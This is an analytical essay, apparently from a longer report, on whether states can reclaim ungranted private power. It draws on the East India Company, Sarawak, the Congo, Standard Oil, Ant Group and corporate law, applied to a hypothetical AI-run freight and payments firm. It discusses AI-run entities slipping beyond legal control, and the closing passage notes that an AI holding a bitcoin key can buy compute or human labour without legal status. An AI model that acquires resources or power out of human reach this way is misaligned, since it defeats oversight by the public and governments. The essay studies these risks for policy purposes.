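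Twenty years later, the *Charter Act 1853* continued the Company's government "Until Parliament shall otherwise provide". It set no fixed term and required no period of notice, so Parliament could now end the Company's rule whenever it chose by passing another Act.

Britain took the Company's powers back in August 1858 with *An Act for the better Government of India*. The preamble recites the trust under which the Company governed and gives one reason for ending it, which is that it was "expedient" for the Queen to govern the territories in her own name. It contains no accusation of abuse or breach of charter against the Company. The first section transfers to the Queen all the rights that the Company held, or could have exercised, over any territory, without distinguishing between rights that came from the Crown and rights that came from Indian rulers.

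Most of the Act is about keeping the government running. The Company's directors had fourteen days to elect seven current or former directors to a new council of fifteen, which would work under a Secretary of State. If they refused, the Queen would choose from among them. The Company's office staff in London became the Secretary of State's staff, and the Queen could compensate those who lost their posts. In India, the officials who had made appointments continued to do so.

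### Burke's argument and the directors' reply

Edmund Burke made Parliament's strongest argument from the charter when he spoke in support of a bill by Charles James Fox that would have put the Company's affairs under commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents called the bill an attack on "the chartered rights of men". Burke knew the objection well, because in 1767 he had feared that ministers were infringing the Company's chartered privileges.

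In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke began by distinguishing two kinds of charter. Magna Carta restrained power and protected rights that people already had, while the Company's charter created power and set up a monopoly. Breaking the first kind attacks the people it protects. The second kind benefits its holder at other people's expense, so the holder cannot claim the same protection.

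He then conceded that the Company's rights were real and that it had bought them from the state "over and over again". These rights included an annual revenue of £7 million, an army of 60,000 men, and power over the lives and fortunes of 30 million people.

But Burke denied that anyone could own such power purely for private benefit. In his view, people are naturally equal, so any political power over them is artificial and its holder must use it ultimately for their good. He saw such power as a trust, which its holder must account for and which can end altogether when the holder departs from its purpose. The Company had to account to Parliament because Parliament had given it that trust. "If the abuse is proved, the contract is broken," he argued, and Parliament recovers its rights.

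Burke set four conditions for interfering with the charter. The abuse had to affect something important, and it had to be great, habitual, and incurable under the Company's existing constitution. This was a harder test than the early charters' condition that the grant should profit the realm.

The directors defended their rights as property and as a promise by the state. In their petition against North's plans, which Srivastava quotes, they claimed the protection of the law of the land and "the public faith of the Nation". In their view, the state had taken the Company's money and should keep its side of the bargain. They argued that the bill of 1783 would seize their property and carry on their trade "at their risk but without their consent or control". This objection is serious because shareholders would bear any losses caused by managers they had not chosen.

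Burke answered the argument from purchase by saying that Parliament had sold "our authority, not our controul", because it had no right to sell its duties. He argued that the payments gave Parliament more reason to act, since otherwise people might think it had sold the lives of millions for money. But he did not show that the shareholders deserved to lose from Parliament's action, and in the end Parliament treated them gently. The House of Lords rejected Fox's bill that December. In 1833 Parliament proceeded by agreement, and in 1858 it did not try to meet Burke's four conditions.

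The trust eventually created by statute also differed from Burke's, which was for the benefit of the people the Company governed. The statutory trust was for the Crown, and when it ended the powers went to the Crown.

### Could Burke's argument reach power that nobody had entrusted?

Part of Burke's argument could apply to power that nobody granted. He said that no political dominion or commercial privilege could be an "original self-derived" right, and he applied this even to rulers who "seem to hold of no human creature". If he was right, people who gain political power without a grant must also use it for the benefit of those under it, and they can lose it if they do not.

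It is harder to say who could take power from an AI-run entity that has no charter. Burke argued that the Company should answer to Parliament because its power came from Parliament, and because only Parliament could grasp the scale of the problem and pass an effective law. The second reason applies even without a charter, so a legislature could use it against anyone within its reach whose power had grown too large for other institutions to check.

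Without a charter, though, Parliament would have been under less pressure to act. Burke told the Commons that if it "had nothing to do with this charter", members might have "some sort of Epicurean excuse" for standing aside, like the gods of Epicurus, who took no interest in human affairs. Because Parliament had authorised the Company, he argued, it would be an accomplice if it did nothing. A government that had never authorised an AI-run firm would lack that reason to intervene, although it might have others.

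Burke's argument would also be hard to apply to a firm like the freight and payments company described earlier. He was talking about political power over people and privileges that exclude others by law, and the firm would have neither. Its customers would have chosen it because it was cheap, and it could say that it merely sold them a service. A government would first have to show that the customers' dependence on the firm had become a form of rule.

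### The same empire without an English charter

If a partnership of London merchants had held the same territories under the same Mughal grants, with the same army but no English charter, Parliament would still have had many of the powers it used against the Company. It could have applied Burgoyne's principle, because the partners were British subjects. It could also have summoned them, taxed them and changed the law that governed them.

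An unchartered partnership with an army the size of the Company's would have needed access to the same lenders and recruits, and Parliament controlled that access. Statute limited how much the Company could borrow on bonds. In 1807 and again in 1811, Parliament let it borrow another £2 million, with the Board of Control's approval. An Act of 1810 allowed the King's officers to enlist men in Britain specifically for the Company's forces.

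Without a charter, Parliament would have had an easier time in one respect, because the partners could not have pleaded chartered rights or complained that the state was taking back what it had sold. Much of the directors' defence depended on the charter, as did the notice periods and repayments that Parliament had to respect. Both sides can therefore use a grant to argue their case, the state for recovering power and the holder for keeping it.

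In other respects the task would have been harder. Parliament would have had no renewal dates and no monopoly to withhold while it negotiated over the territories. It might also have had no single body to deal with. From 1784, ministers governed India by controlling what the directors could tell their officials, and in 1858 they took over the Company's staff as a working organisation. If the partners had quarrelled, or if each had commanded his own officials and troops, the Board of Control would have had no single set of orders to supervise.

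Of the three things a grant may give a state, Britain therefore most needed an identifiable holder. The charter supplied one, but other arrangements, such as a well-organised partnership with one head office, might have done so too. The written terms mattered less, since Parliament changed them by statute when they no longer suited it.

The legal right to withdraw the grant was useful but not necessary. Parliament set an end date for the trading monopoly by giving notice, and Burke used the charter to explain why Parliament had a duty to act. When Parliament took over the government of India, it relied on a trust that the Company had agreed to and that covered powers Britain had never granted.

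The evidence does not settle how much the renewal dates mattered. Four of the eight measures came as a term was running out and the other four did not, so Parliament clearly could act without a deadline. But the Company agreed to the trust at a renewal, and we cannot know whether it would have agreed ten years earlier. Other explanations also fit these events. The Company was in debt in 1773, scandals in India had turned opinion against it, the Crown had its own troops, and the shareholders received compensation. All of these could have put pressure on a company without a charter, or made it easier to settle with.

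The history also includes no example of a harder case, in which the people who commanded the army and collected the revenue were not British subjects and had no office, property or family in Britain. Burgoyne's principle would not have applied to them, and Parliament could not have read their letters or put them on trial without first capturing them. Each measure from 1767 to 1858 worked because the directors were in London and the officials in India obeyed them.

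## Have states reclaimed private power that they never granted?

States have several times reclaimed private power that they never granted. Belgium took the Congo from its own king in 1908, the United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and China restructured the payments firm Ant Group between 2020 and 2023. None of the three states had chartered the power it acted against. Some of these efforts took decades, though, and the owners usually kept most of their property.

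### Governments bought by contract

The closest parallels to the East India Company are private persons who obtained territory from local rulers. In 1841 James Brooke, a veteran of the Company's army, became rajah of Sarawak, on the island of Borneo, by agreement with the sultan of Brunei. Press, in *Rogue Empires* (2017), treats this as a purchase. It was at least partly a purchase, although Brooke had also helped the sultan's government put down a revolt. His title, like the Company's purchases from Indian rulers, came from a local sovereign. Britain had granted him nothing that it could revoke. The sultan had a better claim to take Sarawak back, but he lacked the forces to do it.

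A sale of this kind binds the buyer and the seller, but it does not oblige other states to respect the buyer's borders or sign treaties with him. Stanford News' *Stanford historian follows trail of mercenary European adventurers* distinguishes owning land from owning a government. Brooke needed other states to accept him as a ruler. Britain appointed a consul to Sarawak in the 1860s, and in 1888 it made the country a protectorate and took charge of its foreign relations. The Brooke family continued to govern Sarawak's internal affairs until the Japanese invaded in 1941. In 1946 the third rajah ceded Sarawak to the British Crown, 105 years after the first had acquired it.

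Leopold II of Belgium used the same method on a far larger scale. He acted as a private person, not as king, through the International Association of the Congo, which he controlled and whose agents collected treaties from chiefs in the Congo basin. The treaties behind such claims were often poorly documented. In *How to Start an Empire*, a 2017 interview published by the Toynbee Prize Foundation, Press says that European archives hold many differently worded versions of treaties that should have had a single text. He also found that many of the treaties in Namibia had gone missing.

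Recognition made up for these defects. The United States recognised the Association in April 1884, Germany in November, and other powers around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. According to Press, Leopold and the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, used the conference to turn private empires into legal precedents for colonies in the Congo, Namibia and Cameroon. Governments later gave Leopold's Association much of what a charter would have given it at the start. But their recognition had no end date, and no single government could withdraw it on behalf of the rest.

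Press also argues that Leopold took the idea from Brooke, whom Leopold's biographers mention only in passing. Press's evidence includes the papers of Gerson Bleichröder, Bismarck's banker, which contain many letters exchanged with Leopold. These can show what Leopold and Berlin wanted, but they are weaker evidence of why the other governments agreed to recognition, since several may simply have preferred a minor king in the Congo to a strong rival. Recognition had the same legal effect whatever their motives.

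The territory became the Congo Free State in 1885 and was notorious for the violence with which Leopold's agents extracted rubber. McLynn's *Hearts of Darkness*, a review of Press's book, gives estimates of between five and twenty million deaths and notes that nobody kept a proper census. After years of foreign protest, Belgium annexed the territory in 1908 under a treaty with Leopold. Belgium had no charter to cancel, but it had lent the Free State money, and Leopold was its constitutional monarch. He could still bargain, and Belgium agreed to pay him as well as take over the Free State's debts.

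Press says in the interview that the "rights" of chartered companies and individual rulers remained in legal dispute after private government ended, through the twentieth century and into the twenty-first. In Namibia, then a German colony, prospectors found diamonds on land where a German merchant had once collected treaties. The older companies' rights then became essential to Germany's plan for a diamond cartel to compete with De Beers.

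### How Standard Oil gained its power

John D. Rockefeller held just over a quarter of Standard Oil in 1892, although McLynn compares his ownership of the company to Leopold's ownership of the Free State. Rockefeller's power came from how he and his partners had organised the business, and no sovereign had sold it to them.

John D. Rockefeller and his partners formed the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 and absorbed rival refiners, helped by discounts from the railways. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States* (1911) records the federal government's allegation that by 1882 they controlled 90 per cent of the country's oil business. How much the discounts mattered is disputed. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, a 2025 defence of the company, argues that railways gave them to many large shippers and that Rockefeller was a leading refiner before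 he received any.

In 1882 the owners of about forty companies exchanged their shares for certificates from nine trustees. The trustees voted the shares, chose the directors and paid dividends out of the pooled profits. The trust was not a company, and no law recognised it. Its terms stayed secret for six years, according to the Observatory's *Chapter 14*, from the journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of Standard Oil. When a congressional committee examined the trust in 1888, it could not attribute any business decision to the trustees, because the separate companies had signed all the contracts.

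Tarbell had reasons to dislike Standard Oil. She believed that Rockefeller's railway tank cars had ruined her father, who made wooden oil barrels, and her brother was treasurer of a rival firm. But court records support her account of how the trust worked. The trust directed a large industry without any public document showing who was in charge, and in this respect it is closer to an AI-run entity than the East India Company, whose charter named its officers.

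### Ohio attacks the company's charter

Ohio did have a charter to revoke, because it had incorporated the Standard Oil Company of Ohio. In 1889 the state's attorney-general, David Watson, bought a book about trusts and found Standard Oil's secret trust agreement printed at the end. He saw that the Ohio company had handed its affairs to trustees, most of whom lived outside the state. On 8 May 1890 he asked the Ohio Supreme Court to take away the company's charter for exceeding its powers.

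Powerful people pressed Watson to drop the suit. Marcus Hanna, a leading Ohio Republican, wrote to him about it, and a later attorney-general alleged that there had been six attempts to bribe him. The evidence is incomplete because Watson never published proof of the pressure and the text of Hanna's letter is a reconstruction from memory. But a reporter found Watson's reply in the official files, and in it he refused to give way.

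The company argued that its shareholders had signed the trust agreement as individuals and that the company itself had done nothing. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this defence in *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892). All but seven of the company's 35,000 shares had gone to the trustees, and the judges held that a company is really an association of people, so what they do together to control its business counts as its own act. The judges also gave no weight to the claim that the trust had made oil cheaper. In their view, a monopoly had the same effects on prices and on other people's freedom to trade whether a royal patent or a combination of businesses had created it.

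But the company kept its charter. An Ohio statute required the state to sue for forfeiture within five years of the offence. The state said it had learned of the agreement only in late 1889, but the judges answered that ignorance made no difference unless there was fraud, which the state had not alleged. Ohio had therefore lost its right to revoke the charter while the agreement was still largely secret. The state had twenty years to challenge the use of a particular power, however, so the court could still forbid the company to carry out the trust agreement.

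The trustees appeared to obey. In March 1892 they held a vote to end the trust, and their lawyer assured the certificate-holders there that their interests would "be the same as now". The trustees stayed on to supervise an exchange of certificates for shares in twenty companies. According to evidence in *McDonald v. Haggerty*, an Ohio tax case of 1893, the trust had gone on to wind up its affairs. But by Tarbell's figures, holders had not exchanged 477,881 of the 972,500 certificates a year after the vote, and that number had not changed three years later.

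In 1897 Ohio went back to court and accused the trust of contempt. In January 1899 the owners amended the charter of their company Standard Oil of New Jersey to cover almost any kind of business, including holding shares in other companies. They raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged the trust's holdings for its shares. They now controlled the Ohio company through a New Jersey charter, which Ohio could not revoke. A state's power over a corporate charter is much less effective if the owners can get another charter from a different state.

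### The United States relies on general law

The federal government had not chartered Standard Oil. In November 1906 it sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibited monopolies and combinations that restrained trade between the states, whether or not the people involved had formed a company. The suit named more than sixty firms and seven individuals. Only one defendant resided in the Missouri district where the case began, so the court ordered officials to serve notice on the others wherever they could find them.

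The evidence in the Standard Oil case filled 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages. The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri dated its final decree 20 November 1909 (*U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*, 1911). The Supreme Court upheld the decree on 15 May 1911 and gave the company six months to dissolve (UPI, *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil*, 1911). Justice Harlan dissented from parts of the reasoning but agreed with the break-up.

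The remedy was fairly simple because the New Jersey company controlled its subsidiaries through shares. The courts forbade it to vote those shares and forbade the subsidiaries to pay it dividends. The company then had to hand the shares over to its own shareholders. Chief Justice White wrote that one purpose of the Act was "to protect, not to destroy, rights of property", and the government confiscated nothing.

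How much power the break-up removed is disputed. The same people owned the 34 successor companies, and the Cato Institute reports that Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. It concludes from the owners' gains that the remedy failed, and ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* also takes the view that the break-up did little for competition. But the Cato Institute also cites researchers who tested whether investors had expected the remedy to be ineffective and found no support for that idea. Another of its examples suggests that the break-up did change who made decisions. Standard's headquarters had dismissed as "foolhardy" a plan to build a refining process that more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel of crude oil, but the Indiana company went ahead with it once it was independent.

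Standard had already lost some of its power to competition rather than to the state. Its share of refining fell from as much as 90 per cent in the late nineteenth century to under 70 per cent by 1911, as drillers found new oilfields and rivals such as Gulf and Texaco grew.

The courts could also split Standard along existing lines, because it had grown by acquiring other companies and still ran many of them as distinct firms. American courts have rarely divided a business that grew as a single firm, and the freight and payments firm described earlier might be such a business. Even if a court split it into thirty companies, each with its own shareholders, they might still act as one if they all kept using the same AI system to make their main decisions.

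### Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group grew out of the online retailer Alibaba. It runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, through which it has also sold loans, investment funds and insurance. Ant needed licences for some of this business, so Chinese regulators, unlike the American government in 1906, had grants they could threaten to withdraw. But Ant's market power came from customers and merchants who chose to use the app.

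In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, accused China's financial regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". Within days, and two days before trading was due to begin, they stopped Ant's stock market flotation. The whole company was expected to be worth roughly $310 billion, a, figure that Dalrymple's essay in DT Next wrongly gives as the size of the flotation. The authorities later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion and forced Ant to restructure. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up voting control.

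The campaign against Ant ended in July 2023 with a fine of 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million). Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023) reports that this sum included confiscated illegal income. Caixin Global's *Ant Group Hit With $984 Million Fine as Years-Long Overhaul Wraps Up* (2023) reports that the regulators listed breaches of ordinary rules on corporate governance, consumer protection, payments, money laundering and the sale of investment funds. They did not accuse Ant of having too much power.

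The central bank also ordered Ant to close its mutual-aid platform, Xianghubao, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. The order was probably a formality, because Ant had closed the platform in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023). The fine was also a small matter by 2023, as the headline of Chen and Liu's *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine* (2023) reflects. Their report notes that the wider crackdown had wiped out billions in market value.

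Ant and Alibaba both survived as companies with private shareholders. The regulators said they had corrected most of the problems in the technology firms' financial businesses and would move to "normalised supervision". They had shown that they could stop Ant's plans and change its structure, and by keeping the firm working they avoided having to find someone else to run a payment system that so many people used.

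China's action took two years and eight months, while twenty-one years passed between Watson's petition in Ohio and the Supreme Court's judgment. The Chinese regulators did not first have to win a case before an independent court, which would have taken time and given Ant a chance to resist. They also had unusual influence over the founder. Ma largely disappeared from public life until February 2025, when he shook President Xi Jinping's hand at a televised meeting. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Ant's compliance came from the law and how much from fear of what the government might do next.

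### Comparing the cases

| Case | How the power arose | What the state could have revoked | What the state did | Time taken | What stayed in private hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarawak (Britain) | Agreement with the sultan of Brunei | No grant of its own | Accepted a cession from the third rajah in 1946 | 105 years from Brooke's acquisition | No governing power |
| Congo (Belgium) | Treaties with chiefs, then recognition by other states | No grant of its own | Annexed the territory by treaty with Leopold in 1908 | 23 years from the founding of the Free State | Companies' land and mining concessions |
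| Standard Oil (Ohio) | Mergers, railway discounts and a secret trust | The Ohio company's charter, but only within five years | Forbade the company to carry out the trust agreement | Two years to judgment; evasion complete by 1899 | The whole business |
| Standard Oil (United States) | The same, then a New Jersey holding company | No federal charter | Dissolved the holding company under the Sherman Act | Five years from suit to break-up | All the property, in 34 companies |
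| Ant Group and Alibaba (China) | Dependence on payment and shopping services | Financial licences | Stopped the flotation, imposed fines and restructured Ant | Two years and eight months | Both companies |

Belgium, the United States and China all acted against private power without having a charter to revoke. Standard Oil gives the most direct comparison, because two governments acted against the same business. The federal government broke the company up even though it had no charter to revoke, while Ohio, which did have one, achieved little.

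The difference may owe more to geography than to the kind of law each government used. Standard's owners could avoid Ohio's order by moving control to New Jersey, but they could not avoid a federal order without giving up the American market. Ant was similarly tied to China, where its founder and most of its customers were. A government whose citizens depended on an AI-run entity in another country would be closer to Ohio's position in 1899.

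We can't infer how often states succeed from these cases, which are well known partly because a government eventually acted. When private power goes unnoticed, or a government tolerates it, there is no judgment or treaty of annexation for historians to study.

In every case the state also dealt with people it could find. A rajah signed the cession of Sarawak, and a king agreed to the treaty on the Congo. Standard's nine trustees had an office at 26 Broadway in New York, and Ant's managers promised to comply with the penalty "in all earnestness and sincerity". The Ohio judges' reasoning depended on such people. They wrote that a corporation has "no thought or will of its own" and that everything it does is the act of the individuals behind it, so they set aside the company's separate legal identity and treated the agreement its shareholders had signed as the company's own act. If a court looked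 for the people behind an AI-run entity, it might find owners who had made none of the decisions, or no owners at all.

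## Is incorporation itself a grant that a state can revoke?

Incorporation is a grant, and most states can withdraw it. A government could therefore revoke the corporate status of an incorporated AI-run entity, even if the entity had no charter like the East India Company's. But corporate status does not give a business a monopoly or the right to govern anyone, and if the business loses that status, its owners can still keep most of what made it powerful.

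### From charters to registration

Before the nineteenth century, English merchants who wanted to form a corporation needed a royal charter or an Act of Parliament. They had to explain what the corporation was for, and the Crown could demand something in return. Kaja (2026), in *Essays in law and finance*, calls these demands the state's "asking price" for incorporation.

Kaja collected 260 of the 1,045 royal charters listed by the UK's Privy Council Office and recorded which ones let the Crown revoke the grant or claim money and other assets from the holder. Clauses about assets became rarer over the centuries, but revocation clauses remained about as common in new charters. Among companies and banks, the length of the charter and the geographical reach of the business were among the best predictors of a revocation clause. Kaja argues that the Crown wanted an explicit threat to use against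 distant companies because it found them hard to control.

The evidence about businesses is thin. Schools and universities held 107 of the 260 charters, while companies and banks held only 50, and many of those companies were guilds. Kaja also counted clauses rather than actual revocations, so the study cannot show how often the Crown revoked a charter.

Parliament ended this bargaining in the mid-nineteenth century. An Act of 1844 let businesses incorporate by registering, and an Act of 1855 made limited liability available to them, so that shareholders risked only the money they had agreed to invest. The registrar had no power to ask whether a business would benefit the country. After 1856, few profit-seeking firms applied for royal charters. Kaja suspects that most firms wanted to avoid the Crown's conditions, but concedes that this cannot be tested directly with the data.

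For some decades, registration still tied a company to a stated purpose. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company registered to make railway carriages could not validly contract to build a railway in Belgium, even if every shareholder approved. Lawyers responded by writing purposes that listed every business they could think of. Today a British company's purposes are unlimited unless its own articles restrict them. In Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest American companies, founders need only write that the company may engage in any lawful activity. The freight and payments firm described earlier could therefore move into hospital software, or almost any other business, without exceeding its purpose.

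Some American states also allow public benefit corporations, which commit to a public purpose as well as to profit. According to Kaja, these companies are generally not subject to a revocation clause, and a controlling shareholder could convert one into an ordinary company and drop the commitment.

### Three theories of the corporation

Legal theorists disagree about what a state does when it registers a company. On the concession theory, a corporation exists because the state has granted it that status. Ciepley (2013) defends a modern version in *Beyond Public and Private*, arguing that government grants corporations both their legal personality and their authority over the people inside them. He calls corporations "franchise governments", which private people organise and finance.

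One reason to accept the concession theory is that incorporation binds outsiders. If a shareholder cannot pay her personal debts, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's lorries. The shareholders could not have arranged this by agreement among themselves, because their agreement would not bind creditors who hadn't signed it. On this theory, a state that withdraws incorporation takes back its own grant, although it may have promised to do so only on certain terms.

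The historian Robert Hessen took the opposite view in *In Defense of the Corporation* (1979). He held that a corporation is a contract among its members, so the registrar is more like a clerk who records a marriage than a king who grants a monopoly. Banks and suppliers accept limited liability when they choose to deal with the company, but people the company injures have not agreed to it. Hessen proposed that whoever controls a business should be personally liable to them, but not passive shareholders. If he is right, the state has granted nothing it could revoke. It might still dissolve a company for wrongdoing, but it would need the kind of reason that justifies cancelling any other contract.

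A third theory treats the corporation as a real entity. The German legal historian Otto von Gierke (1841–1921) argued that a lasting group has a life and will of its own, which the law recognises but does not create. Many guilds, towns and churches were older than the states that claimed to have authorised them. On this view, a state can revoke its recognition of a group, but doing so may achieve little because the group may carry on without it, as banned churches and trade unions have done.

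The concession theory fits an AI-run entity best. Hessen's theory requires members who have made an agreement, and Gierke's applies to groups of people with a common life. If an AI-run company had no human members, or only passive owners, state registration would be the most obvious source of its legal personality. A follower of Gierke could reply that a company directed by one AI system has a more unified will than any guild.

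However, choosing a theory does not settle what a state may revoke. The philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926 that lawyers had used each theory to support opposite conclusions. For example, in Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the law creates corporations but still denied that the state could alter the college's charter.

### Dartmouth College and its consequences

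In 1769 the Crown granted a charter to twelve trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In 1816 the state legislature turned the college into a university, raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, and let the governor and his council appoint the new ones. It also created a board of twenty-five overseers who could veto the trustees' most important decisions. Most of the old trustees rejected the new arrangement and sued William Woodward, their former secretary and treasurer, for the college's records and seal. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the trustees in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819).

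Chief Justice Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". But he held that Dartmouth College's charter was also a contract between the donors, the trustees and the Crown, and that New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations. People had given money and land relying on the charter, and the American Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". Marshall also denied that a state gains control over an institution by incorporating it. He reasoned that a legislature could direct a public institution whether or not it was incorporated, so "the incorporating act neither gives nor prevents this control".

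Marshall made an exception for charters that were "a grant of political power", which the legislature could change as it saw fit. The East India Company's right to govern India was a grant of this kind, so even Marshall's rule would not have protected it. The rule would protect the registration of an AI-run freight company, because registration confers no political power. Marshall added that nobody in Britain questioned Parliament's power to annul corporate rights, although using it just after a grant would have been treacherous.

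The decision protected businesses as well as colleges. Justice Story, who agreed with Marshall, gave the example of a bank whose shareholders lose the right to elect its directors. Campbell's *Dartmouth College as a Civil Liberties Case* summarises the rule as one against "arbitrary state legislative amendment or repeal" of private charters. Levy's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)* notes that the Supreme Court has never overruled the decision.

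But Story also wrote that legislatures could avoid the rule by reserving authority over a corporation "in the grant". Many did. In 1831 Massachusetts reserved the right to amend or repeal every charter it granted from then on, and other states put similar clauses into their constitutions. Delaware's current company law is part of every Delaware company's charter, and the legislature may amend or repeal that law at any time.

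In law, then, a Delaware company's status is less secure than the East India Company's was, because it has no promise of notice or repayment. In practice, the modern power is hard to use against one firm. Delaware's reservation concerns the law for all its companies, and many American state constitutions restrict special laws about single corporations. Reformers introduced those restrictions to stop legislators from selling favours. To end one company's existence, a government normally has to go to court.

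### Going to court to end a company

The traditional action is quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority". The government requires the holder of a public privilege to show a right to that privilege. The holder can lose the privilege if it never had that right or has misused the privilege. Ohio used this action against Standard Oil.

The English Crown used quo warranto against two companies that governed American colonies, with very different results. In 1624 the Court of King's Bench annulled the Virginia Company's charter, and James I took over the colony's government. Revoking the charter did recover the company's governing powers for the state, but the company was based in London and nearly bankrupt.

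The Massachusetts Bay Company moved its government across the Atlantic in 1630 and took its charter along. The Crown began proceedings against it in 1635 and ordered it in 1638 to send the charter back. The colonists replied with reasons for keeping it, and civil war soon distracted the King. The Crown did not get the charter annulled until 1684. The Crown had the same legal right against both companies, but only the Virginia Company's leaders were within easy reach.

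Governments can still bring such cases. Delaware's attorney-general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abuse, misuse or non-use of its powers, and British ministers can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest. Registrars also routinely strike off companies that fail to file their accounts, though an AI-run firm could avoid that by filing on time.

Judges are reluctant to dissolve a large organisation that still works. In 2020 New York's attorney-general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a non-profit corporation registered in the state, because its executives had allegedly misused its money. In 2022 the judge dismissed the claims for dissolution but let the other claims proceed. He reasoned that the alleged wrongs had mainly harmed the association and its members, and that milder remedies were available. A government would have an even weaker case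 against an AI-run company that had become indispensable without breaking the law.

### What dissolution removes and what it leaves

When a company dissolves, someone has to wind up its affairs, which means selling its assets, paying its debts and distributing the rest to its owners. A Delaware company continues to exist for at least three years for this purpose. The table shows what typically happens to each part of a business.

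| Part of the business | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Legal personality | It ends when the winding-up is complete |
| Buildings, computers and software | The liquidator sells them or passes them to the owners |
| Contracts | The liquidator completes, transfers or ends them |
| Know-how | Former staff keep it, and whoever buys the AI systems acquires what they can do |
| Customers' dependence | It lasts until they find another supplier |
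| Access to incorporation | The owners can usually register a new company, at home or abroad |

In *Greenwood v. Freight Company*, a case from the early 1880s, the Supreme Court upheld Massachusetts's use of its reserved power to repeal the charter of a freight railway in Boston. The repeal ended the company's right to run trains through the streets, but its property and its claims under existing contracts survived for the benefit of its shareholders and creditors. The repeal mattered because the owners could not regain this special privilege by forming a new company, whereas an AI-run software firm might not need such a privilege.

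Revoking a company's charter can achieve little when its owners can incorporate in another state. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the forfeiture of the North River Sugar Refining Company's charter because the company had joined a trust that controlled most American sugar refining. Ohio would soon fail to get the same remedy against Standard Oil. But in 1891 the sugar trust's owners moved its business into a new company, American Sugar Refining, chartered in New Jersey. The new company bought its main rivals in Philadelphia the next year and soon controlled nearly all sugar refining in the country.

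Owners have similar options in Europe. In the *Centros* case of 1999, two Danes had registered a company in England, where it never traded, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner. The European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch. A country outside such an arrangement has more freedom to exclude foreign companies, but it loses their services if it does.

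A government's main difficulty in dissolving the freight and payments firm would be the loss of services. Work at ports and hospitals would stop unless a buyer kept the AI systems running, and a liquidator would normally look for the highest bidder. The new owner might end up with the same systems, customers and power. The Crown took over the East India Company's army, territories and staff first, and the company was dissolved sixteen years later.

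### Does the state grant property and contracts too?

Two American writers of the 1920s argued that the state also enforces property rights and contracts, so the market power that firms build from them depends on the state too. This is a reason to doubt that most of a firm's power is ungranted, even if incorporation itself adds little to it.

Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer, set out the argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). The law forbids a hungry person to eat food that belongs to someone else, and the police enforce this. She could buy food, but the law protects other people's money in the same way. Unless she already owns something, she has to work for someone who has money, on terms that person will accept. An employer's bargaining power therefore depends on the state's readiness to use force against people who take what they need. Hale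 thought workers coerce employers too, by withholding their labour, and that the law influences how strong each side is by settling what each may withhold.

The philosopher Morris Cohen reached a similar conclusion in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927). Roman lawyers had distinguished *dominium*, the ownership of things, from *imperium*, rule over people. Cohen argued that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", because someone who owns what others need can tell them what to do in exchange for it. He accepted private property but thought that owners' power, like other political power, had to be justified by the public good, much as Burke had argued about the East India Company.

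On this view, the freight and payments firm would hold much of its power by grant. Courts would make its customers pay their bills, police would guard its computers, and copyright and trade secret law would stop rivals from copying its software. The premise that AI-run entities would hold their power without any grant would then be false, unless they could do without these protections.

One objection is that protecting a right differs from conferring it. The state punishes murder, but it does not grant people their lives, and John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people could own things before there were governments. But even if Locke was right, a firm would struggle if no court would enforce its invoices. How much a state could take back therefore depends more on how far the firm relies on enforcement than on where its rights came from.

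A more damaging reply holds even if Hale and Cohen were right that all property and contracts are grants. In that case, a corner shop holds delegated power just as the East India Company did, and a state can withdraw that power only by changing the law for everyone. The Act that Parliament passed in 1858 was about one company, so a brewer in Manchester had no reason to fear for his own business. But a law that weakened trade secret protection or made certain contracts unenforceable would alarm every firm that relied on them. An American legislature could not easily strip one named firm of the law's protection either, because the Constitution also prohibits bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial.

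A general law can still affect very few people or companies, and a state can use one to end a particular company's business. In 1867 Mississippi chartered a company to run a lottery for twenty-five years, and soon afterwards the state banned lotteries. The company argued that its charter protected it, but in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court upheld the ban because no legislature could bargain away its power to protect public morals.

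A lottery was easy to ban because hardly anyone depended on it. A ban on using AI systems to route freight or clear payments would also hurt smaller firms that used similar systems, and their customers. Legislators would need a rule that weakened the dominant firm but left the others able to replace it.

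## Could an AI-run entity own property and make contracts without a grant?

An AI system can control money and strike bargains without a grant from a state, but it cannot own the money or be a party to the bargains in its own name. The law treats only human beings and entities that a state recognises as owners and parties, and an AI system is neither. To get a court to protect the property it controls or enforce the bargains it strikes, it has to act through a human being or a recognised entity. A registered company is the obvious choice, because registration is cheap and few registries ask who will make the company's decisions.

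### Control without legal status

An AI system with no legal status could still control and spend bitcoin. The network moves coins when it receives a message signed with the right private key, a long secret number, regardless of who or what signed it. A program that holds a key can therefore buy computing power or human labour from anyone who accepts bitcoin.

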